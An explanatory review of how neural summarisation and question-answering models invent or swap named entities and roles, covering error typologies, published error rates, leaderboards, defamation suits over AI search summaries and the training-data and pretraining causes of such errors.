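# Hallucinated and swapped entities in neural text generation: causes, detection and evidence

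## What counts as a hallucinated or swapped entity?

Neural text generators are used to summarise documents, translate text and answer questions about a document. In each case the output must stay true to a source, which can be text or data, but sometimes it contains the wrong name. A hallucinated entity is a person, organisation, place or work that appears in the output but not in the source. A swapped entity appears in the source but is put in the wrong place in the output, as when a lawyer or defendant is named as the plaintiff. Both errors usually occur in fluent sentences, so a reader who has not seen the source has little reason to doubt them.

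*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which introduced FactCC, a program for checking summaries against their sources, gives a real example of a swapped entity. In April 2015 CNN reported that Maryland police had taken Nyia Parler, 41, into custody. According to the Associated Press (2015), the authorities accused her of leaving her quadriplegic son, aged 21, in the woods, where he spent four days. A summarisation model turned the CNN story into a sentence about "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41, left in woods for days". The model gave the mother's name and age to her son, which made the suspect the victim. Every word of that phrase also occurs in the CNN article, so checking the summary for names missing from the source would not catch the error.

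An invented news item, shorter than any real one, makes it easier to tell such errors apart:

> Dana Reyes sued Martin Cole in Leeds on Monday. Cole's lawyer, Priya Shah, denied the claim.

A faithful summary of it is "Reyes sued Cole".

### How a model writes a name

A model does not produce even that short summary in one go. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and whatever it has written so far. A selection rule picks one token (often the likeliest), the token joins the text, and the calculation runs again. When a name takes several tokens, its probability is a product, and Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, compute it that way:

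P("Dana Reyes") = P("Dana" | source, text so far) × P("Reyes" | source, text so far, "Dana")

If a model gives the first piece of a name a probability of 0.6 and then gives the second 0.9, the whole name has a probability of 0.54. Because the model generates the name in pieces, it can go wrong partway through. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London, from which one model produced "Nigel Goldsmith" and another "Zac Goldwin". The basic procedure doesn't check the finished name against the source.

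A mechanism called attention connects the output to the source. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and has to adjust that vector to the context. *Transformers (II)* (O'Connor, 2025) gives the example of "bank", which means the side of a pond or a financial institution depending on the words around it. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2025) explains the core of the calculation for the third token of a text. The model takes the dot product of that token's vector with the vectors of the first, second and third tokens (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results) and treats the dot products as similarity scores. It then rescales the scores into weights that sum to one and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Working models first multiply the vectors by learned matrices, and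 they repeat the operation many times, in parallel and in successive layers.

When the model is about to write the word after "sued", attention can draw on "Reyes", "Cole" and "Shah", the surnames of three people in the same dispute, at once and in different proportions. The output is correct only if the model's internal state also links each name to that person's role in the dispute. Researchers call this link binding.

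### Names and roles

In the narrow sense, an entity is a named person, organisation, place or work, but some studies use a broader definition. Cao and colleagues also count dates and numbers as entities, whereas Kryściński and colleagues group dates and other numbers separately from names. Two "entity error" totals may therefore not cover the same things.

A semantic role is the part that an entity plays in an event. Jurafsky and Martin (2023), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the topic as "Who did what to whom". The *agent* deliberately causes the event. The *theme*, which many authors call the *patient*, is the participant that the event most directly affects. Roles stay the same when the grammar changes, so XYZ Corporation is the buyer whether it "bought the stock" or somebody "sold the stock" to it. The roles in a lawsuit are easy to identify, although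 Jurafsky and Martin note that there is no agreed complete list of roles or formal definition of "agent".

One way to make roles explicit is to write each event as a row of slots. The checker in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) uses seven: agent, negation, relation, patient, recipient, time and location. The first sentence of the invented item becomes

(Reyes, none, sued, Cole, none, Monday, Leeds)

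Exchanging the first and fourth entries gives a different lawsuit with exactly the same names. An accurate list of the names in a summary therefore cannot show that the summary is correct.

### Faithful is not the same as true

Faithfulness is agreement with the source. Factuality is agreement with the world. An output can have either one alone.

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a test document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where they took place according to the document, "Mars" is the faithful answer and "Paris" is the unfaithful one. Cao and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which a model summarised a news story that mentions only "Mr Juncker" and called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The office and first name were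 correct, but neither was in the source.

Cao and colleagues think the Juncker summary is not a mistake, or at least not a harmful one, since the addition tells the reader who the man is. Maynez and colleagues also accept additions that are true and improve the summary. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) are stricter in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, where they say a summary should contain only what a reader can deduce from the article. Their rule penalises some sentences that few readers would object to, but anyone with the source can apply it. Judging whether an addition is true requires an outside authority, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial.

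The terminology in this literature is misleading because most work on summarisation calls an unfaithful statement a "factual error" even if it is true. Pagnoni and colleagues write "factuality" throughout but treat the article as the only source of facts, so they measure faithfulness. Kryściński and colleagues use "factual consistency" to mean adherence to the source "without guarantee that the information is true".

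### Five ways to get the lawsuit wrong

Against the invented source, each of these summaries contains one error.

- "Reyes sued Daniel Frost." Frost is an *out-of-source entity*: the source neither contains nor implies the name.
- "Shah sued Cole." This is an *in-source substitution*. Shah is in the source, but as Cole's lawyer, and the name stands where "Reyes" belongs.
- "Cole sued Reyes." Both names are right and their roles have changed places, which makes it a *role inversion*.
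- "Cole sued Cole." One name fills two roles that the source gives to different people, an *entity duplication*.
- "Reyes sued Cole. She denied the claim." The pronoun has a *wrong reference*. It reads as Reyes, but it was Shah who denied the claim, and the summary never mentions Shah.

The Parler summary fits best under duplication. Her name appears both in her own role, as the person awaiting extradition, and in her son's, as the person in the woods. The error is harder to notice than the one in "Cole sued Cole" because the two roles belong to different events, so the sentence doesn't sound absurd.

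### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The oldest widely used distinction is based on where an error's content comes from. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination *intrinsic* if the model misuses information from the source, and *extrinsic* if it adds information that a reader could not infer from the source. By these definitions, "Reyes sued Daniel Frost" is extrinsic, and the substitution, the inversion and the duplication are intrinsic.

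*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines the terms slightly differently. It calls output intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on "Cole's lawyer, Daniel Frost, denied the claim" when the source names the lawyer as Shah. The sentence is intrinsic under the survey's definition because it contradicts the source, but extrinsic under the other because the name comes from outside the source. The reverse happens with a summary that Maynez and colleagues discuss, which called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". They class it as intrinsic because its terms come from the article, but they say only that the article "does not confirm" it, which would make it extrinsic under the survey's definition.

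Bang and colleagues later redefined both terms to cover chatbot answers, many of which have no source text. Under their definitions, an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one is inconsistent with, or unsupported by, the input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this usage, which makes all five wrong summaries above intrinsic, including the Daniel Frost one. Rates of "extrinsic" error in a 2021 paper and a 2026 paper may therefore measure different things, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing them.

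### The FRANK typology

Two categories are too few to describe what went wrong in a sentence. FRANK, the collection of human-labelled news summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues built, uses seven. It starts from the semantic frame, which is an event or relation, expressed by a predicate (usually a verb), together with its participants. Core participants, such as the two parties to a lawsuit, are essential to the meaning, while non-core elements, such as time and place, add circumstances. The first three types below are errors inside one frame, the next two are errors in how statements connect, and the last two cover statements that a reader cannot check against the source.

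| FRANK type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate error | The event or relation itself | "Reyes thanked Cole." |
| Entity error | A core participant, or an attribute of one | "Shah sued Cole." |
| Circumstance error | Time, place, manner or similar detail | "Reyes sued Cole on Friday." |
| Coreference error | A pronoun or other back-reference with a wrong antecedent or none | "Reyes sued Cole. She denied the claim." |
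| Discourse link error | The order or causal link between statements | "Reyes sued Cole because Shah denied the claim." |
| Out-of-article error | Information that is absent from the source | "Reyes sued Daniel Frost." |
| Grammatical error | Grammar so broken that the sentence has no clear meaning | "Reyes the sued have claim." |

The entity category matters most here. Pagnoni and colleagues state that it includes swapped participants as well as wrong names. If Reyes sued Cole in the source, then "Shah sued Cole", "Cole sued Reyes" and "Cole sued Cole" all receive the same label, so a count of entity errors does not separate wrong names from reversals. The category also excludes some wrong names. A wrong city in "Reyes sued Cole in York" is a circumstance error because the place is not a core participant, though an annotator might also reasonably call it out-of-article.

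Later researchers tried to combine FRANK with the intrinsic/extrinsic split, with conflicting results. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, a test set in which people inserted single errors into summaries, divided predicate, entity and circumstance errors into intrinsic and extrinsic versions. They left coreference errors undivided, on the grounds that the split is generally ambiguous for a pronoun. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, needed to merge FRANK with other datasets and converted whole categories at a stroke: entity and out-of-article errors became extrinsic noun-phrase errors, and coreference errors became intrinsic ones. Applied to the lawsuit, the schemes give this:

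| Wrong summary | FRANK | Ma and colleagues | Tang and colleagues, converting from FRANK |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reyes sued Daniel Frost." | Out-of-article | Extrinsic entity | Extrinsic noun phrase |
| "Shah sued Cole." | Entity | Intrinsic entity | Extrinsic noun phrase |
| "Cole sued Reyes." | Entity | Intrinsic entity | Extrinsic noun phrase |
| "Cole sued Cole." | Entity | Intrinsic entity | Extrinsic noun phrase |
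| "Reyes sued Cole. She denied the claim." | Coreference | Coreference, no split | Intrinsic noun phrase |

In the last column, a summary is labelled "extrinsic" even though all its names come from the source. Tang and colleagues noticed this problem when they checked their conversions by hand. The conversion for FRANK was the least accurate of the four datasets, and they found that its entity errors could be either intrinsic or extrinsic.

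People also have trouble applying the categories. Pagnoni and colleagues had three annotators label each of 4,942 summary sentences. The annotators' agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.58 on whether a sentence was faithful, but only 0.39 on the type of error, counting only sentences that all three had rejected. Ma and colleagues asked their writers to produce specific kinds of errors and had to relabel 16% of the results. One common mistake was to supply a word as an extrinsic error when it was already in the article.

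Kryściński and colleagues had earlier considered a finer typology that would separate misattributed quotations from wrong subjects. They rejected it because they thought it would imply that models reason about text as people do. That objection seems too broad, since a label like "role inversion" describes a difference between two texts and doesn't imply anything about how the model produced it.

More recent work creates some of these errors separately when making test material but does not always label them separately. *AMRFact* (2023) creates entity errors either by exchanging agent and patient or by replacing a name with another from the same document, but gives both the same label. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, still build on FRANK. Their entity errors include swapped names but also over-shortened phrases, such as "net revenue" for "net revenue attributable to the parent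 company". They use a separate procedure to merge two sentences and assign both sets of actions or attributes to a single subject, which is very nearly what happened to Nyia Parler, and they label the result a coreference error. For summaries of conversations, *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) has a category called speaker misattribution, which again covers both swapped and misidentified speakers.

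## How often do generated texts get names and roles wrong?

Most studies count wrong names together with other errors, so few report separate rates for invented names, swapped names and reversed roles. Counts by human annotators from 2020 and 2021 show that errors about who did what were among the most common in news summaries. For the large language models that came later, researchers mostly publish one overall rate of unfaithful output. That rate depends heavily on the test, and for GPT-5 it ranges from under 4% to about 30%.

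### News summaries in 2020 and 2021

Pagnoni and colleagues built FRANK from two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, which uses BBC articles. They took 250 articles from each and collected summaries from five models for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum, 2,250 in all. The model summaries have three sentences on average for CNN/DailyMail and one for XSum. They counted a summary as wrong if most of its annotators found an error in at least one sentence.

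By that rule, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries were wrong. The paper gives 60% for the two together, although its own figures imply about 65%. On CNN/DailyMail, the most frequent types were entity errors and coreference errors, which both often involve confusion about who is meant. On XSum, they were out-of-article errors and entity errors. An out-of-article error can be any unsupported detail, so the XSum result doesn't measure how often names were invented.

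Error rates on CNN/DailyMail varied widely between models. A basic recurrent network made errors in 74% of its summaries, and a system called Bottom-Up did so in 62%. A pointer-generator network, which can copy words from the article, made errors in 26%. BART and BERTSum, which were first trained on large amounts of general text (pretraining), had rates of 27% and 23%. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute the pretrained models' gains to fewer errors within single events, a category that includes entity errors. Errors in pronouns and in the links between statements made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

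Copying helped little on XSum, where a one-sentence summary has to compress and rephrase. More than 96% of the pointer-generator's summaries contained errors, and so did 83% of those from even the best model, the pretrained BertS2S.

Maynez and colleagues had studied 500 XSum articles a year earlier. They counted intrinsic errors (misused content) and extrinsic errors (added content) separately, and also had annotators check the summaries BBC journalists had written. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one such error.

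| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S (pretrained transformer) | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The first two columns add up to more than the third because some summaries contain both kinds of error. The journalists added outside information as often as the models did, but their additions were presumably true, whereas over 90% of the models' extrinsic errors were false. The intrinsic column is the closest measure of swapped names and roles, though it covers any misused content. All four models misused content from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. The pointer-generator had the lowest extrinsic rate of the four models but the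 highest intrinsic rate, so a model that copies more from the source can still misuse what it copies.

The two studies also reported different error rates for the same models. Maynez and colleagues found errors in 73% of BertS2S summaries and 75% of pointer-generator summaries, while Pagnoni and colleagues found them in 83% and more than 96%. Maynez and colleagues counted an error only if all three annotators had marked the same word, while Pagnoni and colleagues required only a majority. The samples of articles also differed in size, but the difference in counting rules probably explains much of the gap.

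### Conversations, meetings and medical consultations

Among recent work, *DIAL-SUMMER* comes closest to a human count of how often models confuse speakers. Its annotators read 192 summaries of chats between a person and an AI assistant. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote all the summaries. The annotators found at least one hallucination error in 70.3% of them. That rate is high for a capable model, partly because the strict rules count exaggerations as errors, along with questions that the summary turns into statements.

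Most single types of hallucination error occurred in roughly 15% to 30% of summaries. Speaker misattribution affected at most 24%, which is the share of summaries that the study reports had at least one error at the level of the whole dialogue. That figure can't include skipped turns, because they alone affected 29.7% of summaries, and assumptions about a speaker's gender or race never occurred. The 24% therefore covers only misattribution and turns told in the wrong order.

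These chats were an easy case in one respect because they had only two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant". A meeting with eight named people offers many more chances to credit the wrong person.

Another category, wrong linking, covers items from the conversation that the summary connects incorrectly. In the paper's opening example, an assistant recommends *Young Sheldon* on Netflix, learns that the user has only Peacock, and then suggests *Brooklyn 99*. The summary puts *Young Sheldon* on Peacock, which is a binding failure because the title is right but the streaming service is wrong. It also corrupts the name of the other series to "Brooklyn 90".

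In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) covered a broader range of conversations, having 28 models each summarise 1,800 of them. One language model split the 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million short factual statements, then checked each statement against the conversation. GPT-5 did best, with 96.4% of its statements supported, and GLM-Z1-9B, a small open-weight model, did worst, with 91.0%. The study doesn't break the unsupported statements down by type, so a wrong speaker counts the same as a wrong date.

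GPT-5's statements were supported 98.2% of the time for meetings but only 93.1% of the time for everyday chats. Meetings averaged 8.1 speakers and more than 10,000 tokens, while chats averaged 2.1 speakers and about 215 tokens. If mixing up speakers were the main source of error, one would expect more errors for meetings. Part of the explanation may be that a summary of a long meeting can leave out whatever is hard to get right. GPT-4o included only 36.5% of the key facts from meetings, but 97.6% of what it wrote was supported.

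Summaries of doctor–patient consultations fell in between, with 3.5% to 6.9% of statements lacking support, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues call this a critical concern because of the stakes in medical records, but the figures don't show how many of the errors concerned a person, a drug or a diagnosis.

Models that reason at length before answering were no more faithful than models that answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had 95.7% of its statements supported, against 96.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9%, against 95.3% for the direct version. These gaps are small, and the model that checked the statements makes mistakes, so the evidence that reasoning doesn't improve faithfulness is stronger than the evidence that it reduces it.

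### Swapped treatments in clinical trials

Role inversion can be dangerous in medicine, because swapping a drug and its comparator can reverse the reported result of a trial. Wallace's lecture slides, *Evaluating AI systems*, reproduce an analysis of a related error. A fine-tuned language model extracted findings from clinical trial reports, recording the treatment, comparator, outcome, a sentence of evidence and the direction of the effect for each. In about 12.3% of the extracted findings, the treatment, comparator and outcome matched the reference but the direction did not.

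The analysis names two causes and doesn't count them separately. In some rows the model had exchanged treatment and comparator, and the direction had flipped along with them. Suppose that the trial found this:

(aspirin, placebo, pain, significantly decreased)

The model's row would then read:

(placebo, aspirin, pain, significantly increased)

Both rows describe the same result. In the remaining cases, the model worded the outcome differently. In the reference, the drug canagliflozin significantly decreased "body weight", while in the model's output it significantly increased "body weight reduction", which is again the same result.

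The 12.3% therefore does not measure how often findings were reversed. A harmful inversion would swap the treatments but keep the direction, as in "placebo significantly decreased pain compared with aspirin". The analysis gives no figure for such inversions. It does show that comparing rows slot by slot can count a harmless inversion as an error, so any future count of role inversions would have to check the meaning of the whole row.

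### Leaderboards for summaries and document-based answers

Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs one of the best-known rankings of how faithfully models summarise text. Each model summarises the same articles and is told to use only the information in them. Vectara's own checker, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

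In August 2025 the best models on Vectara's original test had hallucination rates below 1%, with 0.6% for Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B and 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because the top scores were so close together, Vectara replaced the test's 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, including legal, medical and technical texts and some articles as long as 32,000 tokens. The lowest rate on the new set at launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates rose because the new set has many longer and more complex articles, not because the models got worse.

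Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a Grounding test, which requires a model to base its answer on a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Grok 4 54.7%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score in the suite, but on Grounding it scored about five points below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap larger than the margins of error. Gemini 3 Pro also did poorly in Vectara's results, so two separate sources suggest that a stronger model is not necessarily more faithful.

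Neither ranking reports wrong names or roles as a category, and nor do the overall rates on a second Vectara leaderboard, which the company describes in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and then answers from them. This leaderboard covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from structured data. It replaces HHEM with a language model given examples of errors labelled by people. Vectara says the limitations of existing detectors prompted the change, which is a reason to treat small differences on the HHEM ranking with caution.

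*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) includes questions about entities that do not exist. The correct response is to say that the documents contain nothing about them. With 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM-4.5 never invented an answer, although that version of the test had few such questions. With 128,000 tokens, Granite-4-Tiny, a small model from IBM, invented one 96.3% of the time. Most models did worse as the documents grew longer. Because the questions supply the false names, these rates show how easily such a name can mislead a model, not how often a model will introduce one by itself.

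### Errors per name, per sentence and per summary

GPT-5 appears in three of these tests, with very different results.

| Test | What counts as an error | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | An unsupported statement in a summary of a conversation | 3.6% |
| Vectara | A summary of an article that fails the checker | Over 10% |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | An answer from a document that is not accurate | 30.4% |

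Part of the difference comes from the unit. Suppose that a model writes 100 summaries, each with three sentences and two names per sentence, which makes 600 names, and that 30 of the names are wrong. The error rate per name is 5%. The other rates depend on where the wrong names fall:

| Position of the 30 wrong names | Per name | Per sentence | Per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 30 summaries | 5% | 10% | 30% |
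| All six names in each of 5 summaries | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The same model could truthfully advertise a 5% error rate or admit to a 30% one. If errors strike independently, with probability p for each item, a text with n items contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The summaries that Zhou and colleagues collected contain about 22 statements each. With 3.6% of statements unsupported, the formula gives 1 − 0.964²² ≈ 0.55, so more than half of the summaries would contain an error. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and they are unlikely to be fully so. If every statement in the affected summaries were wrong, only 3.6% of summaries would contain errors. If no summary had more than one error, about 79% would.

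Even so, the unit cannot explain everything in the GPT-5 table. A rate of 55% per summary would be far above Vectara's, and the two tests also differ in their source texts, their checkers and how serious an error must be to count.

The error rate per sentence can also be estimated from the rate per summary. If 43% of three-sentence CNN/DailyMail summaries contain an error, independent errors would put the rate per sentence at about 17%. XSum summaries have one sentence, so their rate is 92% by either measure. The gap between the two collections is therefore much wider per sentence than per summary. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, an error type that occurs in 20% of the 192 summaries, in one sentence each time, affects fewer than 5% of the 835 sentences.

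Changing the unit can even reverse a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counts software packages that models recommend but that don't exist. This tests factuality rather than faithfulness, but the choice of unit has the same effect. Of five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mentioned, 5.02%, and the lowest rate per output, 2.15%. Its rate per output was low mainly because it refused 31.51% of the requests, and a refusal counts as an output without errors. Without refusals, its rate per output would be about 3.1%. Vectara avoids this problem by excluding refusals and publishing each model's answer rate next to its error rate.

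### People and companies with the wrong record

Several legal cases concern AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google shows with its search results. In June 2026, a Munich court found that AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). Google contests the ruling.

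The Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports that the Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google for $1.5 million. Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) quotes his statement of claim, which alleges that AI Overviews wrongly said he had been sentenced for "sexual assault and internet luring" and given a 20-year listing as a sex offender. He also alleges that a First Nation in Nova Scotia called off a concert in December 2025 after community members saw such descriptions and complained. Details this specific may have come from another person's record, in which case the Overviews attached MacIsaac's name to someone else's history.

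An Illinois case is more directly relevant to faithfulness because the disputed answer cited a source. James Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving life without parole and cited Wikipedia. According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such statement, Google later described him as serving life for the murders of three women, and in June 2026 an Overview listed him as serving the same sentence in Butner, North Carolina. *Black Bird* is about Keene's dealings with a suspected serial killer, so Google's system may have merged the two men. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026. Keene amended his complaint on October 14, and Google had not yet responded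 to the new version. The allegations remain unproven.

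## Why do models write names that the source does not contain?

A name that is missing from the source must come from the model's training. Some summaries in the training data contain names that their source documents do not, and models learn to imitate them. Models also learn associations from general text, such as the one between Japanese names and Japan, as well as specific facts that can conflict with a source. These causes overlap, so it is often impossible to tell which one produced a particular wrong name.

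### Training summaries that add names

A summarisation model learns from pairs of articles and human-written summaries, which researchers call references. At each position in a reference, training adjusts the model to make the token that the human wrote more likely. In symbols, it reduces

loss = −Σ log P(rₜ | source, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

where rₜ is the reference's token at position t. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the article supports that token.

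Suppose the reference for the invented lawsuit were "Dana Reyes sued Martin Cole of Harrow Homes", but the news item never mentions Harrow Homes. If the model gives "Harrow" a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.7 at a probability of 0.5. The model can reduce the loss by memorising this pair, or by learning that summaries often name a company at this point and guessing a likely one. Either way, it learns to write names that are not in the source.

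XSum has many references like this because its creators used the introductory sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. Journalists tend to give a person's full name and position at the start and shorten them afterwards, which is probably why the source in the Juncker example has only "Mr Juncker".

*Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (Xiao and Carenini, 2022) measured the share of entities in reference summaries that also occur in the article (entity precision). It was 80.41% for CNN/DailyMail and only 39.85% for XSum. An XSum reference has 2.7 entities on average, so typically more than one is missing from the article. The problem also occurs outside news, since one of two collections of scientific papers scored 39.12%. These figures somewhat overstate the problem because names were matched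 as text, so a name written in a different form counts as missing.

Models trained on XSum learn to add names that the article does not contain, though they seem to add fewer than the reference summaries do. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 entities in 800 XSum summaries by BART and found that about 30% did not follow from the article. They used human judgement, while Xiao and Carenini matched text, so the two studies' percentages are only roughly comparable.

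Cleaner references help but don't eliminate the problem. Xiao and Carenini also trained PEGASUS, another pretrained summarisation model, using only the XSum pairs in which every entity in the reference occurs in the article. On test articles chosen in the same way, about 23% of the entities in its summaries were still missing from the source. Imitation of bad references in the summarisation data can't explain those entities. In one of their XSum examples, the article was about a statue in Portsmouth, and PEGASUS placed the statue in Hampshire. Portsmouth is in Hampshire, but the article doesn't mention the county, so the model must have learned the connection elsewhere.

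### Associations from pretraining

An association from pretraining can outweigh an explicit statement in the source. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) showed this with names and nationalities. They collected Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people of 15 nationalities and used the opening paragraph of each as a source. They replaced the person's name with a name from another country and left the rest of the paragraph unchanged.

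Researchers took a paragraph about Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who had won the French 100-metre title five times, and changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara. A BART model trained on XSum then wrote that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The paragraph does not mention Japan, Tokyo or the athlete's parents.

The researchers counted a summary as hallucinated when it gave the nationality associated with the inserted name instead of the one in the biography. They also tested the pretrained models directly by having them fill in the blank in "[Name] is a citizen of ___".

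| Origin of the inserted name | BART: wrong nationality in summary | BART: nationality guessed from name | PEGASUS: wrong nationality in summary | PEGASUS: nationality guessed from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 54.5% | 1.4% | 18.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 71.2% | 4.6% | 44.0% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 35.3% | 1.6% | 15.7% |

The rates were far higher for some pairs of countries. When a Vietnamese name appeared in a Japanese person's biography, BART called the person Vietnamese 66% of the time. European names also caused many errors in Asian and African biographies, where BART got the nationality wrong in 21% of summaries on average, compared with only 6% in American and European ones.

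PEGASUS made fewer errors mainly because it copied more, and copying a phrase such as "from France" keeps the country from being changed to, say, Japan. On average, PEGASUS copied about 8.5 consecutive tokens from the source at a time, compared with about 2 for BART.

The more reliably the pretrained model could match a country's personal names to that country, the higher the error rate tended to be. The rank correlation was about 0.8 for both models (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). Only the name changed in each biography, so something about the name must have triggered the false nationality. The correlation alone would not prove that the association between name and country causes the errors.

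BART can make these errors without having memorised anything about the individual. To test whether it had memorised the Wikipedia page of the real Naoki Tsukahara, Ladhak and colleagues inserted names from outside Wikipedia. They got a similar pattern, with error rates of 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, against 4% for German and 2% for French.

The reason Asian names have such a strong effect is less clear. Ladhak and colleagues suggest three explanations, which they did not test: pretraining text may stereotype Asian people, languages such as Japanese and Korean are closely tied to a single country (whereas Swahili is not), or the spelling of some names may be easier to recognise.

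The experiment also helps to separate the effects of pretraining from those of the summarisation data. BART made fewer of these errors after training on CNN/DailyMail or *New York Times* summaries instead of XSum. Its error rate on XSum also fell, from 12.9% to 6.7%, when the researchers left the original network unchanged and trained only small added modules called adapters. The same nationalities were still the most affected in each case. Plausibly, the summarisation data determines how often a model adds details, while pretraining determines which ones.

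BART and PEGASUS are now old models, and the size of the effect in current ones is an open question. *AdvSumm* (2025) reuses the biographies to test a method for reducing bias, so researchers are still working on the problem. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found that gender bias, where it appeared in summarisation models and general chat models, was also often linked to hallucinations.

### Stored facts that conflict with the source

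Besides loose associations, models store specific facts in their parameters, which researchers call parametric knowledge. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a passage contradicts such a fact. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another entity. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany" after they had changed it to "Taiwan" in the passage.

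They summarised the results with a memorisation ratio:

M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 60 times and something else 20 times, M is 20/80, or 25%, because the ratio excludes the 20 other answers.

For a T5 model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, M was 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training data and 1.5% on questions whose answers did not. Larger models relied more on memory. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, M rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions with answers that occurred in the training data.

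M was also higher for models trained on poorly matched passages, many of which lacked the answer. As with XSum, such training rewards the model for producing something that isn't in the text. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to the training data, M fell from 27.1% to 1.9%.

A conflict can also make a model invent an answer instead of recalling one. In a sample of 40 answers from the main test that fell outside the ratio, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. One altered passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model translated the name as "the oiled bird", which is neither the substitute nor the correct "The Crazy Chicken".

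Later work partly revised the view that models keep giving memorised answers when the source contradicts them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested systems that read several passages and found that they still gave the original answer in 2% to 15% of cases after researchers altered all the evidence. It traced this almost entirely to training on the question-answering data, not to pretraining. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that models' persistence with memorised answers was an artefact of crude substitutions. A passage about the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917 is obviously implausible, and models accept a false passage much more readily when it is coherent.

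*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports similar behaviour in newer models. Four of the five models tested followed a single conflicting passage about 94% to 100% of the time, whether or not they had been certain of the original answer. Models can give a source too much weight as well as too little. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which the paper cites, an unrelated passage made models abandon an answer they knew in over 60% of cases.

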